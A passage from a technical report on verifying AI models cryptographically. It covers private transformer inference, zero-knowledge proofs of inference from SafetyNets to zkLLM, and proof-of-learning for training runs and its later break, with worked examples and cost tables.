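Later researchers applied these methods to transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems published since 2022. The largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection had 340 million weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. That was still the record in July 2026, when the largest public models had passed a trillion weights. One system, FLUTE, ran a model with 70 billion weights but encrypted only part of the calculation.

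Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Das and colleagues collected published costs per token for models with 7 to 13 billion weights:

| System | Method | Time per token | Traffic per token | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | MPC with three servers | 164 s | 2.1 GB | One further token, after the model has read the prompt |
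| SIGMA (2024) | MPC with two parties and a trusted dealer | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB | The calculation without its preparation |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Homomorphic encryption and MPC, two parties | 832 s | 5.6 GB | The whole calculation |
| NEXUS (2025) | Homomorphic encryption | 52 s | Not listed | An average over 32 queries run together |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems because they were measured on different hardware and under different assumptions. SIGMA looks fastest, but its dealer must first distribute 255 to 419 GB of keys for each query. A single query on NEXUS would take about 28 minutes. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems had directly comparable published results, and in that pair one team had rebuilt the other's system.

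Newer designs continue to get faster. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines homomorphic encryption with MPC and reports running times 1.3 to 9.8 times shorter than those of earlier systems of the same type. The tests used models in the style of GPT and BERT, a language model from 2018. *SecMoE* (2026) notes that existing systems tend to use basic models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are much smaller than those used in practice.

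At BumbleBee's speed, a test of a thousand questions with one-token answers would take nearly ten days and transfer 5.6 terabytes of data. That might be tolerable for a yearly inspection. For a model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project between two minutes and four hours per token, depending on the method. They estimate an overhead of three to five orders of magnitude over running the model without cryptographic protection.

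An inspector would probably face higher overhead than these figures suggest. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume semi-honest parties and four protect against malicious ones. Only seven run the original model exactly, and most of the others approximate its functions or change its design.

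## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference, from SafetyNets to an ImageNet model

In multiparty computation, the inspector's server has to take part in every multiplication. With a zero-knowledge proof, the laboratory runs its model alone and then sends the inspector a short proof that the output is correct. In 2017, these proofs reduced the inspector's work but required her to have the model's weights. By 2022, a laboratory could prove the output of a network that classifies ordinary photographs while keeping its weights hidden.

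### Why checking can be cheaper than computing

Multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, takes up most of a neural network's running time. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test of whether someone has multiplied two matrices correctly. Suppose a customer sends a server the matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the matrix B, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The server returns C, with rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), as their product.

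The customer could multiply A and B herself. But she can also pick a test vector, such as r = (1, 1), and compare A(Br) with Cr:

Br = (2, 3), A(Br) = (8, 18), Cr = (8, 18).

The two results match. If the server had changed the 8 in C to a 9, Cr would be (8, 19) and the test would fail.

A server that knew the test vector in advance could cheat by returning a false product with rows (5, 3) and (10, 8), which also gives (8, 18) because the two errors in the first row cancel out. The customer therefore picks r at random after the server has answered. With r = (1, 2), for example, the true product gives (12, 26) and the false one gives (11, 26). If she works modulo a prime p and picks each entry of r from all p values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p.

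The test saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the standard method takes a billion multiplications, while the test takes three million.

### SafetyNets

To use this test on a whole network, the customer would need the outputs of every layer. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) avoids this by checking the network backwards from its final output. The method is designed for a customer who pays a cloud company to run a network and worries that the company will save money by running a simpler one.

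Their method uses the sum-check protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, in a version that the computer scientist Justin Thaler designed for matrix multiplication. To see how it works, let A be the weights of the last layer, B the inputs to that layer, with one column for each of two images, and C the outputs. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and write each matrix as a formula:

A(s, j) = 1 + 2s + j

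B(j, t) = 2 − j − 2t + 3jt

C(s, t) = 4 + 6s − 2st

For zeros and ones, the formulas give the entries of the matrices, so C(1, 0) is 10. They also accept other numbers, and the rule for multiplying matrices still holds:

C(s, t) = A(s, 0)·B(0, t) + A(s, 1)·B(1, t).

The customer picks random values, say s = 2 and t = 3. From the outputs the server sent her, she calculates C(2, 3) = 4. The server must now show that the right-hand side also equals 4. It sends her the polynomial

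g(j) = A(2, j)·B(j, 3) = 8j² + 36j − 20,

and she checks that g(0) + g(1) = −20 + 24 = 4. She then picks another random number, say j = 3, and finds that g(3) = 160. Since she knows the weights, she can work out that A(2, 3) = 8, so B(3, 3) must be 20.

The claim about the whole output is now a claim about a single number calculated from the last layer's inputs. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer before, so the customer repeats the procedure layer by layer until she reaches the images, which she sent herself. A layer with 1,024 inputs takes ten rounds instead of one, but the two sides exchange only about 40 numbers.

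If the server had changed the 8 in C to a 9, C(2, 3) would be 10, and the server would have to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 10. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the false polynomial would almost certainly differ from the true one at the customer's random j, making the server's next claim false too. The server would have to keep making false claims until the customer compared the last one with her own images. Ghodsi and colleagues work modulo a prime of at least 61 bits, which makes the server's chance of escaping detection less than one in a billion.

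As in CryptoNets, the network must square numbers where it would normally apply ReLU. The customer calculates the final softmax herself. Ghodsi and colleagues found that networks with squaring were about as accurate as the same networks with ReLU, reaching 99.4 per cent on MNIST's handwritten digits and about 75 per cent on a speech recognition test. For the speech network, which had three hidden layers of 2,000 units each, checking was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network. The server's work increased by 5 per cent, and a batch of 2,048 inputs added less than 8 kB of messages.

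But SafetyNets does not hide the weights, because the customer needs them to calculate A(2, 3). The proof also convinces only the person who chose the random numbers. Ghodsi and colleagues left privacy to future work and noted that methods offering it usually have higher overhead.

### Turning a network into constraints

To keep the weights secret, the prover has to show that it knows numbers that satisfy a public list of equations. Converting a network into these equations takes several steps, which differ between systems. Kang and colleagues describe theirs in detail.

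**Whole numbers.** Like secret sharing, the proof needs whole numbers, which it handles in a finite field, here the integers modulo a 254-bit prime. Kang and colleagues therefore start with a quantised network, which stores each weight as an 8-bit integer q. This stands for the decimal

w = (q − z)·s,

where z is a fixed offset and s a scale. If z is 128 and s is 0.05, then 140 stands for 0.6. The scale is itself a decimal, so they replace it with a fraction. With 3/64 in place of 0.05, the weight becomes 0.5625. Such rounding slightly reduces the network's accuracy but makes the proof much faster.

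**Constraints.** The prover writes all the numbers in the calculation into a large grid, and the constraints are equations that the cells must satisfy. For example, a constraint for multiplication requires a·b − c = 0 in every row where it applies. Most of the work in an image classifier consists of dot products, for which Kang and colleagues use the constraint

c = (x₁ − z)·w₁ + … + (x_N − z)·w_N.

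With inputs of 130 and 140, an offset of 128 and weights of 30 and −4, c must be 2·30 + 12·(−4) = 12. Other constraints require two cells to be equal, which forces the prover to use the output of one layer as the input to the next.

**Lookup tables.** ReLU isn't a polynomial, so in older proof systems the prover had to split each number into bits to show whether it was positive. Kang and colleagues instead list every possible input to ReLU with its output in a table, and require each pair in the grid to match a row of the table. If the layer's scale is 3/4, the 12 above becomes 9 and the pair is (9, 9), while a dot product of −12 would give (−9, 0). The table also caps results at 255 so that they fit into 8 bits again. Separate tables for every layer would require more computation, so they use the same divisor throughout the network, which lets all the layers share one table.

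**The hash.** Further constraints calculate the public Poseidon hash that ties the proof to the committed weights.

The prover then turns each column of the grid into a polynomial and commits to it. A certain combination of these polynomials is zero at every row exactly when every row satisfies the constraints. If the prover falsely claims that it is, a random check will almost certainly expose the lie, much as in Freivalds' test. The prover also mixes random values into the columns so that the few values it reveals can't be used to learn anything about the weights.

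The verifier normally has to choose the random point. In Halo2, the proof system that Kang and colleagues use, the prover instead calculates it from a hash of everything it has committed to so far. The prover cannot control the result, so anyone can check the proof later, including a court that took no part in the inspection. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, note that systems of this type avoid the trusted setup that many other zk-SNARKs need.

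The proof covers only the quantised network, which differs slightly from the original. A laboratory that serves the original to customers would therefore be running a model that the proof does not cover. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* addresses this with a system that proves calculations in double-precision floating-point arithmetic.

### vCNN, ZEN and zkCNN

Convolutions were difficult for the first systems that hid an image classifier's weights. In a convolution, the network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and calculates a dot product at each position. For a kernel of l numbers and an image of n numbers, the straightforward method takes about l × n multiplications, each with its own constraint.

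Lee, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *vCNN*, reduced this to about l + n by treating the kernel and the image as polynomials. Take a kernel (1, 2) and a strip of image (3, 4, 5). Their polynomials multiply to

(1 + 2Z)(3 + 4Z + 5Z²) = 3 + 10Z + 13Z² + 10Z³.

The middle coefficients, 10 and 13, are the dot products of the reversed kernel with (3, 4) and (4, 5). The prover therefore only has to show that one polynomial is the product of two others, instead of proving every multiplication separately.

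Lee and colleagues report that this made proofs 20 times faster for a simple MNIST network and 18,000 times faster for VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier. Peng and colleagues give vCNN's proving time for VGG16 as eight hours on an ordinary four-core processor. If both figures are right, the older method would have taken about 16 years, so the 18,000-fold gain must be partly an estimate.

ZEN, by Boyuan Feng and colleagues (2021), was one of the first compilers for zero-knowledge proofs of inference. It automatically converts a trained network into constraints, which earlier researchers had written by hand, and uses a form of quantisation that needs fewer constraints. It can prove either a single output or a model's accuracy on a test set.

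In *zkCNN*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021) returned to the sum-check protocol and designed a version for convolutions. For large inputs, the prover does less work than it takes to compute the convolution itself. They also added proofs for ReLU and for max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small region of the image. They report a proof for VGG16 in under 90 seconds. Their system could also prove the network's accuracy on 20 images.

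*Mystique* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presented the first zero-knowledge proofs for networks with more than 100 layers. But the proofs were very large. Peng and colleagues list a size of nearly a gigabyte for ResNet-101, which has 42.5 million weights.

| System | Network | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vCNN (2020) | VGG16 | 8 hours | 19.4 s | Not listed |
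| ZEN (2021) | ShallowNet and LeNet, two small networks | 147–4,710 s | 0.02–0.47 s | 192 bytes |
| zkCNN (2021) | VGG16, 15 million weights | 88.3 s | 0.06 s | 341 kB |
| Mystique (2021) | ResNet-101, 42.5 million weights | 262 s | Not listed | 0.99 GB |

The figures for vCNN, ZEN and Mystique come from Peng and colleagues, and those for zkCNN come from its own paper. Each team used different hardware. According to Kang and colleagues, vCNN, ZEN and zkCNN handled only MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of colour pictures 32 pixels wide).

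Even comparisons between these systems rest partly on estimates. Liu and colleagues claim in the abstract of *zkCNN* (2021) that their scheme is 1,264 times faster than existing ones, but a summary published with the paper describes this as an estimate relative to vCNN. By that estimate, vCNN would take 31 hours for VGG16, while the survey gives eight. The same summary says zkCNN is 213 times faster than ZEN for LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10.

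### A hidden model for ordinary photographs

In October 2022, Kang and colleagues published the first zk-SNARK for a network that classifies full-resolution photographs from ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories. The network, MobileNet v2, was designed for phones, and its standard version has about 3.5 million weights. They tested three smaller versions on a rented server with 128 virtual processors. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs whose correct category is among the network's five best guesses.

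| Size setting | Image width | Top-5 accuracy | Setup | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 96 pixels | 59.1% | 94 s | 163 s | 0.7 s | 6,528 bytes |
| 0.5 | 224 pixels | 75.7% | 938 s | 1,531 s | 6.3 s | 7,552 bytes |
| 0.75 | 192 pixels | 79.2% | 1,341 s | 2,458 s | 10.3 s | 5,952 bytes |

The provider runs the setup once for each architecture and can reuse it if the weights change, but every photograph needs its own proof. The most accurate version took 15 times as long to prove as the least accurate, but all the proofs were between 6 and 7.6 kB.

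Checking the proof is slow compared with SafetyNets. An ordinary computer runs MobileNet v2 in a fraction of a second, which is less time than the verifier needs to check the proof. This hardly matters to an inspector, who cannot run the network because she does not have the weights.

The times in the table leave out the hash of the weights. Kang and colleagues found that calculating it inside the proof takes about as long as proving the inference. A proof that ties an answer to an approved model would therefore take about five and a half minutes for the smallest version and perhaps 80 minutes for the largest. The computation needed to check commitments remained a problem for later systems. Peng and colleagues write that it can account for most of the total for larger models, and that two designs from 2024, Apollo and Artemis, aim to reduce it.

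### The comparison with earlier systems

Kang and colleagues claim their system is between ten and a thousand times faster than earlier work. They could not reproduce any of the earlier systems, so they estimated the least time each would need for their smallest MobileNet. Their own system took 163 seconds, and their lower bounds for the others are 1,597 seconds for zkCNN, 20,000 for ZEN, 31,011 for the hybrid system pvCNN and 172,800 for vCNN.

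For ZEN and vCNN, they used the time that each original paper reported for a network needing fewer operations than MobileNet. But their figure of 20,000 seconds for ZEN is more than four times the longest ZEN time in the survey by Peng and colleagues, and their 48 hours for vCNN is six times the survey's figure. For zkCNN and pvCNN, they scaled up published results.

The figure for zkCNN matters most because zkCNN was the fastest competitor. It proved an inference of VGG16, which has 15 million weights, in 88 seconds, yet Kang and colleagues estimate that it would need 18 times as long for MobileNet, which has far fewer weights. The number of weights is a poor measure of the computation required, since a convolution reuses the same weights at every position and MobileNet's images were larger. But the estimate depends heavily on the scaling method, and only a test of both systems on the same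 network could show which is faster.

Their stronger claims do not depend on speed. They proved inference on photographs of realistic size, with short proofs that anyone can check and a commitment to the weights. They also used a general-purpose proof system that other programmers maintain, and wrote a translator that turns models from TensorFlow Lite, a common software package, into constraints.

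### Checking a sample instead of everything

A provider could not afford to prove every answer at these prices, so Kang and colleagues calculate how many proofs a customer needs to check a model's accuracy or to catch a provider that substitutes false answers.

To measure accuracy, the provider commits to its architecture and weights, and the customer commits to a test set by publishing its hash. Both put money into escrow. The customer then sends the test questions, and the provider returns its answers with a proof for each. If the accuracy falls short of the agreed target, the provider loses its deposit. Otherwise, the customer pays for the proofs. The deposits discourage customers from ordering expensive proofs without paying and providers from collecting free test sets. An inspector with legal powers could use the protocol without deposits.

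The number of tests follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that a sample of N questions overstates the accuracy by more than ε is at most

exp(−2Nε²).

For a margin of five percentage points and a 5 per cent chance of error, this gives

N = ln(20) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600.

The paper misprints the exponent as −2ε²/N, which would mean that more tests give less certainty, but its sample sizes match the correct formula. The fairness test discussed earlier needed about 740 people for the same margin because it had to rule out errors in both directions, whereas a customer only needs to check that the model isn't worse than it looks.

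Kang and colleagues estimate that 600 proofs for the smallest MobileNet would cost about $100. A margin of 2.5 points would take 2,396 proofs and cost $399, and a margin of one point would take 14,979 proofs and cost about $2,500. They argue that this is affordable for a medical or financial model, since a moderately large training dataset can cost $85,000. On the server they used for their timings, 600 proofs with hashes would take about two days.

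Catching false answers takes fewer proofs. The provider returns its predictions without proofs, and the customer sends a hash of each input and answer to the escrow service. She can demand proofs for any of them until the end of the round, and a provider that cannot supply them loses its deposit. Since the provider doesn't know which answers she will check, any false answer puts its deposit at risk.

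If 5 per cent of the answers are false, the chance that 72 random checks miss all of them is 0.95⁷², or about 2.5 per cent. These checks would cost $12. To detect a 1 per cent rate of false answers, the paper lists 366 checks at a cost of $61. It also lists 183 checks for a rate of 2.5 per cent, but 183 is the number for 2 per cent, and 2.5 per cent would take only 146.

The number of checks does not depend on how many answers the provider gives. Kang and colleagues compare the $61 with the $1,500 that Google's image recognition service would charge for a million pictures, and conclude that verification would add 4 per cent to the price. This assumes that proofs for Google's model would cost no more than proofs for the smallest MobileNet, which is unlikely.

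Sampling works well against a bank that uses the wrong model for all its customers to save money, but badly against one that changes only a few decisions. If a bank replaced one loan decision in 10,000, for example to refuse a particular journalist, 366 random checks would have less than a 4 per cent chance of finding it. The journalist would need the right to demand a proof of the bank's decision on her loan.

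Kang and colleagues also describe a case in which the model is public and the data are secret. Suppose a court orders a company to hand over every document about a matter. The company commits to its documents by hashing them, and the other side sends a model that recognises relevant ones. The company then proves the model's output for each document and hands over only those it classifies as relevant. But the company could leave documents out before hashing them, or invent harmless ones. To guard against this, officials could sign a hash of each government record when they create it, and a judge could let the other side inspect a random sample of other kinds of records.

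### What a proof of inference leaves open

A proof of this kind shows that an output was computed from a particular input and a set of committed weights. It does not measure the quality of the weights, so a laboratory could produce valid proofs for the useless outputs of a model filled with random numbers.

The proof also does not show where the weights came from. The constraints for inference would be the same if the laboratory had stolen the weights from a competitor or trained them on data it had no right to use.

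The inspector must also trust several things outside the proof. Someone has to confirm that the input is true, for example that the applicant earns the income listed on the form, and check that the constraints describe the intended network, since an error in the translation could let false answers through. The bank can still ignore the model, so a proof that it recommended a loan does not show that the applicant received one.

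### Proofs for language models in 2025 and 2026

*TeleSparse* (2025), which also uses Halo2, reduced the memory needed to produce proofs for image classifiers by 67 per cent and the proving time by 46 per cent. It removes some of the network's weights and adjusts others so that the lookup tables can be smaller. These changes lower accuracy by about 1 per cent. As with quantisation, the proof applies to customers' answers only if the provider uses the altered network to produce them.

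Inference is harder to prove for language models, partly because of their size and because their attention layers, which relate each word to the others, require softmax. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) describe two earlier approaches in *ZKTorch*. Translating a whole model into one general circuit, as Kang's group did in 2022, is too slow for large models. Protocols designed for one type of network are faster but need redesigning when the networks change. ZKTorch divides a model into basic operations, proves each with a specialised protocol and combines the proofs. They report proofs at least three times smaller than those of specialised systems, and proving up to six times faster than with a general-purpose one.

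The largest models proved this way have several billion weights. ZKML, a general-purpose system from 2024, took about an hour to prove an answer from GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 117 million weights. The same year, Haochen Sun and colleagues introduced zkLLM, which uses a graphics processor and special protocols for lookup tables and attention. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), it was the first system to prove inference for a language model with 13 billion weights, taking under 15 minutes for a sequence of 2,048 tokens. That is less than half a second per token, whereas the multiparty systems in the previous section took tens or hundreds of seconds for models of similar size. The comparison somewhat overstates zkLLM's advantage, because zkLLM processes a long text in one pass. Its prover also has an easier task, since it can see both the weights and the question.

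| System | Model | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 | 3,652 s | 18.7 s | 28 kB |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes | Under 3 s | Under 10 kB |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion weights | 150 s per token | Not listed | Not listed |

The two proof sizes for zkLLM come from different sources and are inconsistent, because the larger model should not have a much smaller proof. The figure for zkPyTorch comes from its developer, Polyhedra, which says it used a single processor core. Polyhedra also reports producing a proof for VGG16 in about 2.2 seconds, 40 times faster than zkCNN in 2021.

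Proving still takes far longer than running the model. *zkComposer* (2026) measured zkGPT, a 2025 system, on a machine with 192 processor cores and 755 GB of memory. Producing 64 tokens took 95 milliseconds and proving them took 148 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. The paper attributes part of the difficulty to building a single proof for the whole model, which requires more memory as the calculation grows.

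*NanoZK* (2026) instead produces a separate proof for each layer. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a second part that processes every token separately. The proof for each part takes up 3.2 to 3.7 kB, regardless of the part's size. Proofs from the existing system EZKL grew to over 14 MB for blocks with a width of 512, and proving larger blocks required more than the 64 GB of memory available. The largest width tested was 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model. The second part of a block took about 6.3 seconds to prove at every width because the grid had a fixed number of rows, some of which smaller models left empty. The proving time for attention grew with the width and would limit the method for larger models.

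Another way to save time is to accept a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values with a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets it reveal one value without revealing the rest. It then reveals the values along a path through the network, and the client checks that each follows from the ones before. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check takes 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2 with 7 billion weights.

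The method is fast because it checks only part of the calculation, so a server that altered a few values elsewhere in the network could pass a single check. The proof is also larger, at about 3.4 MB, and about half of it consists of the model's weights and the hashes that authenticate them. Llama-2's 7 billion weights take up about 14 GB at two bytes each, so one proof reveals roughly 0.01 per cent of the model. After about ten thousand proofs along different paths, an inspector could have collected many of the weights that the laboratory wanted to keep secret.

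## Proof-of-learning: checking that a training run took place

A proof of inference does not show where the model's weights came from. To check that, an outsider needs evidence from the training run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* that developers keep a log during training, so that a verifier can later repeat parts of the run and compare the results.

Proof-of-learning was meant for ownership disputes and distributed training, not for regulation or arms control. In an ownership dispute, two parties claim the same model and a court must decide who trained it. A blog post by the group that proposed it, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), compares owning a model to owning a car, because the buyer spent money on the car and the developer spent computing power on the model. In distributed training, a company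 divides a training run among many outside computers and wants to know that each one did its share, because a faulty or malicious machine could return wrong results and spoil the model.

### Why they chose to repeat the work

Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. It then finds the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way:

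W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇L(W_{t−1}),

where W stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

For example, a model with one weight, w, might predict y as wx. If the loss on an example is ½(wx − y)², the gradient is x(wx − y). Suppose training starts from w = 2 with a learning rate of 0.1. The example x = 1, y = 5 has a gradient of −3 and moves the weight to 2.3. A second example, x = 2, y = 4, then has a gradient of 1.2 and moves it to 2.18.

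A cryptographic proof of training would have to cover every training step, and a real run takes thousands. The proof systems available in 2021, such as SafetyNets and vCNN, covered only inference, and they required changes to the algorithm, which Jia and colleagues objected to. Jia and colleagues wanted developers to train as before and only keep a log. A verifier could then check the run by repeating calculations, which is the simplest kind of check and requires no new mathematics. This approach lacks the guarantees of cryptography, so they had to argue for its security mainly from experiments.

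### What the developer records

The log contains the weights after every k steps, which Jia and colleagues call checkpoints. It also lists the examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a date. The encryption stops a thief from copying the log, and the date shows who had the log first.

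The training data can stay private until a dispute arises, when the verifier asks for the batches she needs and checks them against the hashes. Without the hashes, a dishonest prover could wait to see which steps she picked and then invent data to fit them.

### How the verifier checks the log

The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random. Without this test, a thief could present stolen weights as a random start, train them for a few more steps and show a genuine log of those steps. Developers draw starting weights from a few well-known distributions, such as a bell curve around zero. For each layer, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of weights below each value with the share that the distribution predicts. A large gap means the weights probably did not come from that distribution.

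In the experiments, this test detected training after an average of seven steps in one network and a single step in another, when both were still barely better than guessing. But Jia and colleagues reject a start if any layer fails at the 1 per cent level. With 20 independent layers, that would wrongly reject about one honest start in six. A verifier would therefore need a stricter cut-off for each layer.

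Many developers start from an existing model instead of random weights. They must then also supply the log for that model and for each model before it, back to one that started from random weights. The chance of error grows with the number of logs. If a genuine log passes 95 per cent of the time, a chain of ten genuine logs passes only 60 per cent of the time.

The verifier next measures the distance between each checkpoint and the one before it. In every epoch, meaning one full pass through the training data, she picks the Q largest changes. She loads the checkpoint before each of these, repeats the k training steps and accepts the result if

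d(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where W′ is her result, W the next checkpoint in the log, d a measure of distance and δ the tolerance. In the one-weight example, she would start from 2.3, use the second batch and get 2.18. If the log gave 2.6, the difference of 0.42 would expose it.

The verifier checks the largest weight changes because honest training moves in small steps to avoid overshooting. Joining the logs of two unrelated runs leaves a large jump where they meet. When Jia and colleagues tried this, checking the largest change in the epoch exposed the fake every time. Checking the same number of steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump.

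### Why the results never match exactly

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics processors add many numbers at once in an order that can vary between runs, so the same training program run twice on the same data can produce slightly different weights.

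Jia and colleagues model this noise as a small random term added at every step. They prove that, if the noise at each step is independent and follows the same distribution, uncertainty about the final weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of possible training paths therefore grows exponentially. If each step could go only two ways, ten steps would allow 1,024 paths.

They measured the effect on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small pictures with 100 categories instead of ten. Each set has 50,000 training images. With 128 images in a batch, an epoch takes 390 steps, and the full run of 200 epochs takes 78,000.

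To have a scale for the errors, they trained pairs of models independently and measured how far apart the final weights were. The table gives the results for ResNet-20 as fractions of that distance:

| What the verifier repeats | Largest error, as a fraction of the distance between independent models |
|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with software settings that reduce randomness | 0.569 |

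A verifier who repeats the whole run from the same start, with the same data in the same order, gets a model almost as different from the original as an unrelated one. The special software settings slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. For ResNet-50, they did not reduce the reproduction error.

The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest repetition and much smaller than the distance between independent models. The blog post sets it at about a hundredth of that distance. For ResNet-20 the distance is about 71, so the tolerance would be about 0.7, while repeating one step gives an error of about 0.07. The right value depends on the hardware, the network, the data and the number of steps between checkpoints, so someone must calibrate it before each verification. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could set acceptable ranges.

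### What a check costs

If an epoch has S steps and the verifier repeats Q stretches of k steps in each, she repeats a fraction Qk/S of the training. She also sees a good deal of the data, because developers usually shuffle the examples between epochs and each check reveals a different selection. Over E epochs, the expected share of the dataset that she receives is

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E.

For the ResNet-20 run, with one stretch checked per epoch, this gives:

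| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints in the log | Storage at 2 bytes per weight | Training repeated | Dataset revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 42 GB | 0.26% | 40% |
| 12 | 6,500 | 3.5 GB | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| 390 | 200 | 0.1 GB | 100% | 100% |

Jia and colleagues stress that developers often save one checkpoint per epoch anyway, and that the error is still acceptable at that interval, so the log would take up no extra space for weights. But each stretch between checkpoints would then be a full epoch, and checking even one stretch per epoch would mean repeating the entire run. To reduce the compute needed for checking, the developer has to save far more often.

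ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion. At 2 bytes per weight, one GPT-3 checkpoint takes up 350 GB and a thousand would take up 350 TB. The verifier needs all of them to find the largest changes between checkpoints. Common training methods also keep running averages of past gradients for every weight. The verifier needs these to restart the run, and storing them could triple the total.

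The rule of checking a few changes per epoch would also need to change for large language models. Developers often train these models on most of their text only once, so a run may contain just one epoch.

### What the verifier gets to see

Proof-of-learning shows that training took place but does not keep the details private from the verifier, who receives the finished weights, many earlier versions of them and much of the training data. Encryption only keeps the log from everyone else. Jia and colleagues assume that the verifier is honest and trusted. A court might fit that description, but an inspector from a rival state would get everything the laboratory wanted to protect.

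Jia and colleagues suggest that the developer and the verifier use secure multiparty computation to keep the data private, though this adds overhead. Storing hashes instead of checkpoints would save space, but ordinary hashes do not work because the verifier's weights always differ slightly from the developer's, and the smallest difference produces a completely different hash. Locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar data similar codes, might help, but it is difficult to find a bound on the permitted difference that suits every choice of epochs, checks and checkpoint intervals. Jia and colleagues left that problem to future work.

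*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would let developers train on its data and use proof-of-learning to check that they had not used any other dataset. A complete training log would expose a developer that trained on data it had privately collected from the web before training on the trust's data, because the run has to begin with random weights and every later step has to use data from the trust. The paper acknowledges that commercial developers may not want to hand over such a log, since it includes the weights.

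### The claim that forging costs as much as training

Jia and colleagues required that verifying a log use no more computing resources on average than training the model, and that forging one use at least as many as training does. They considered a thief who has the finished weights and the training data but does not know the order of the batches or the random starting weights.

The thief could try to work backwards from the finished weights. This is easy in the one-weight example, where the first step turned w into 0.9w + 0.5, so a result of 2.3 must have come from 2. Nobody has such a formula for a deep network. The thief has to guess the earlier weights, run a training step from them and check whether the result matches the later weights, which takes at least as much computation as the original step.

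The experiments supported this. When Jia and colleagues worked 50 steps back from a trained ResNet-20, the steps they recovered had errors of about 0.048 on the scale above, compared with 0.001 for honest ones. The resulting weights also failed the test for a random start. In a smaller network, LeNet-5, working backwards took at least ten times as much computation as training. They conjectured, but did not prove, that this method would always take at least as much computation as training.

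Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found the security claim false because a cheater could produce a log that passed verification with a small fraction of the computation needed for training. Congyu Fang wrote the paper with all seven researchers who had proposed proof-of-learning the year before.

They then asked what it would take to prove such a scheme secure. One requirement is a tolerance loose enough that the verifier accepts honest developers but tight enough that she rejects false logs. Fang and colleagues prove that for any required rate of accepting honest steps, each step has a smallest tolerance that achieves it. But nobody knows how to calculate that tolerance, because the noise depends on the machine, the software and the current weights. The original paper assumed that the noise followed the same distribution throughout,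 which they now call an oversimplification. There may also be no tolerance that both accepts nearly all honest steps and rejects nearly all false ones.

To save work by checking only some steps, a verifier also has to choose them so that they include at least one false step whenever the log contains any. This requires knowing how each step in a training run depends on the others, which researchers who study training methods have not worked out.

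The hardest problem is whether knowing the finished weights reduces the computation a thief needs to construct a genuine training path that ends at them. In the one-weight example, the total loss on both examples has a single valley, with its lowest point at 2.6. Anyone, including the thief, who trains for long enough with small enough steps will reach that point. The loss of a deep network has many valleys, and independent runs end in different ones. Two separately trained copies of ResNet-20 were about 71 apart, although the weights of each were only about 55 from zero. Nobody has shown whether knowing where one run ended reduces the computation needed to construct a genuine path to the same point. Fang and colleagues tried to build such paths and failed, but they do not treat this as proof that it is impossible.

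They conclude that nobody can currently prove such a verification method robust, because a proof depends on open problems in learning theory. As a partial remedy, they recommend more cryptography. For instance, a developer who commits to the whole dataset in advance cannot make up data later.

Proof-of-learning would be even harder to use for inspecting a laboratory. The cost argument assumes a thief who wants to avoid paying for training, but a laboratory that wanted to hide its use of banned data might pay for a second, innocent-looking run. It would also know its own random numbers and the order of its batches, unlike the thief in the original analysis. Even an unforgeable log would show only that one run took place, not that the laboratory had trained no other models.

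### Verifying the training data

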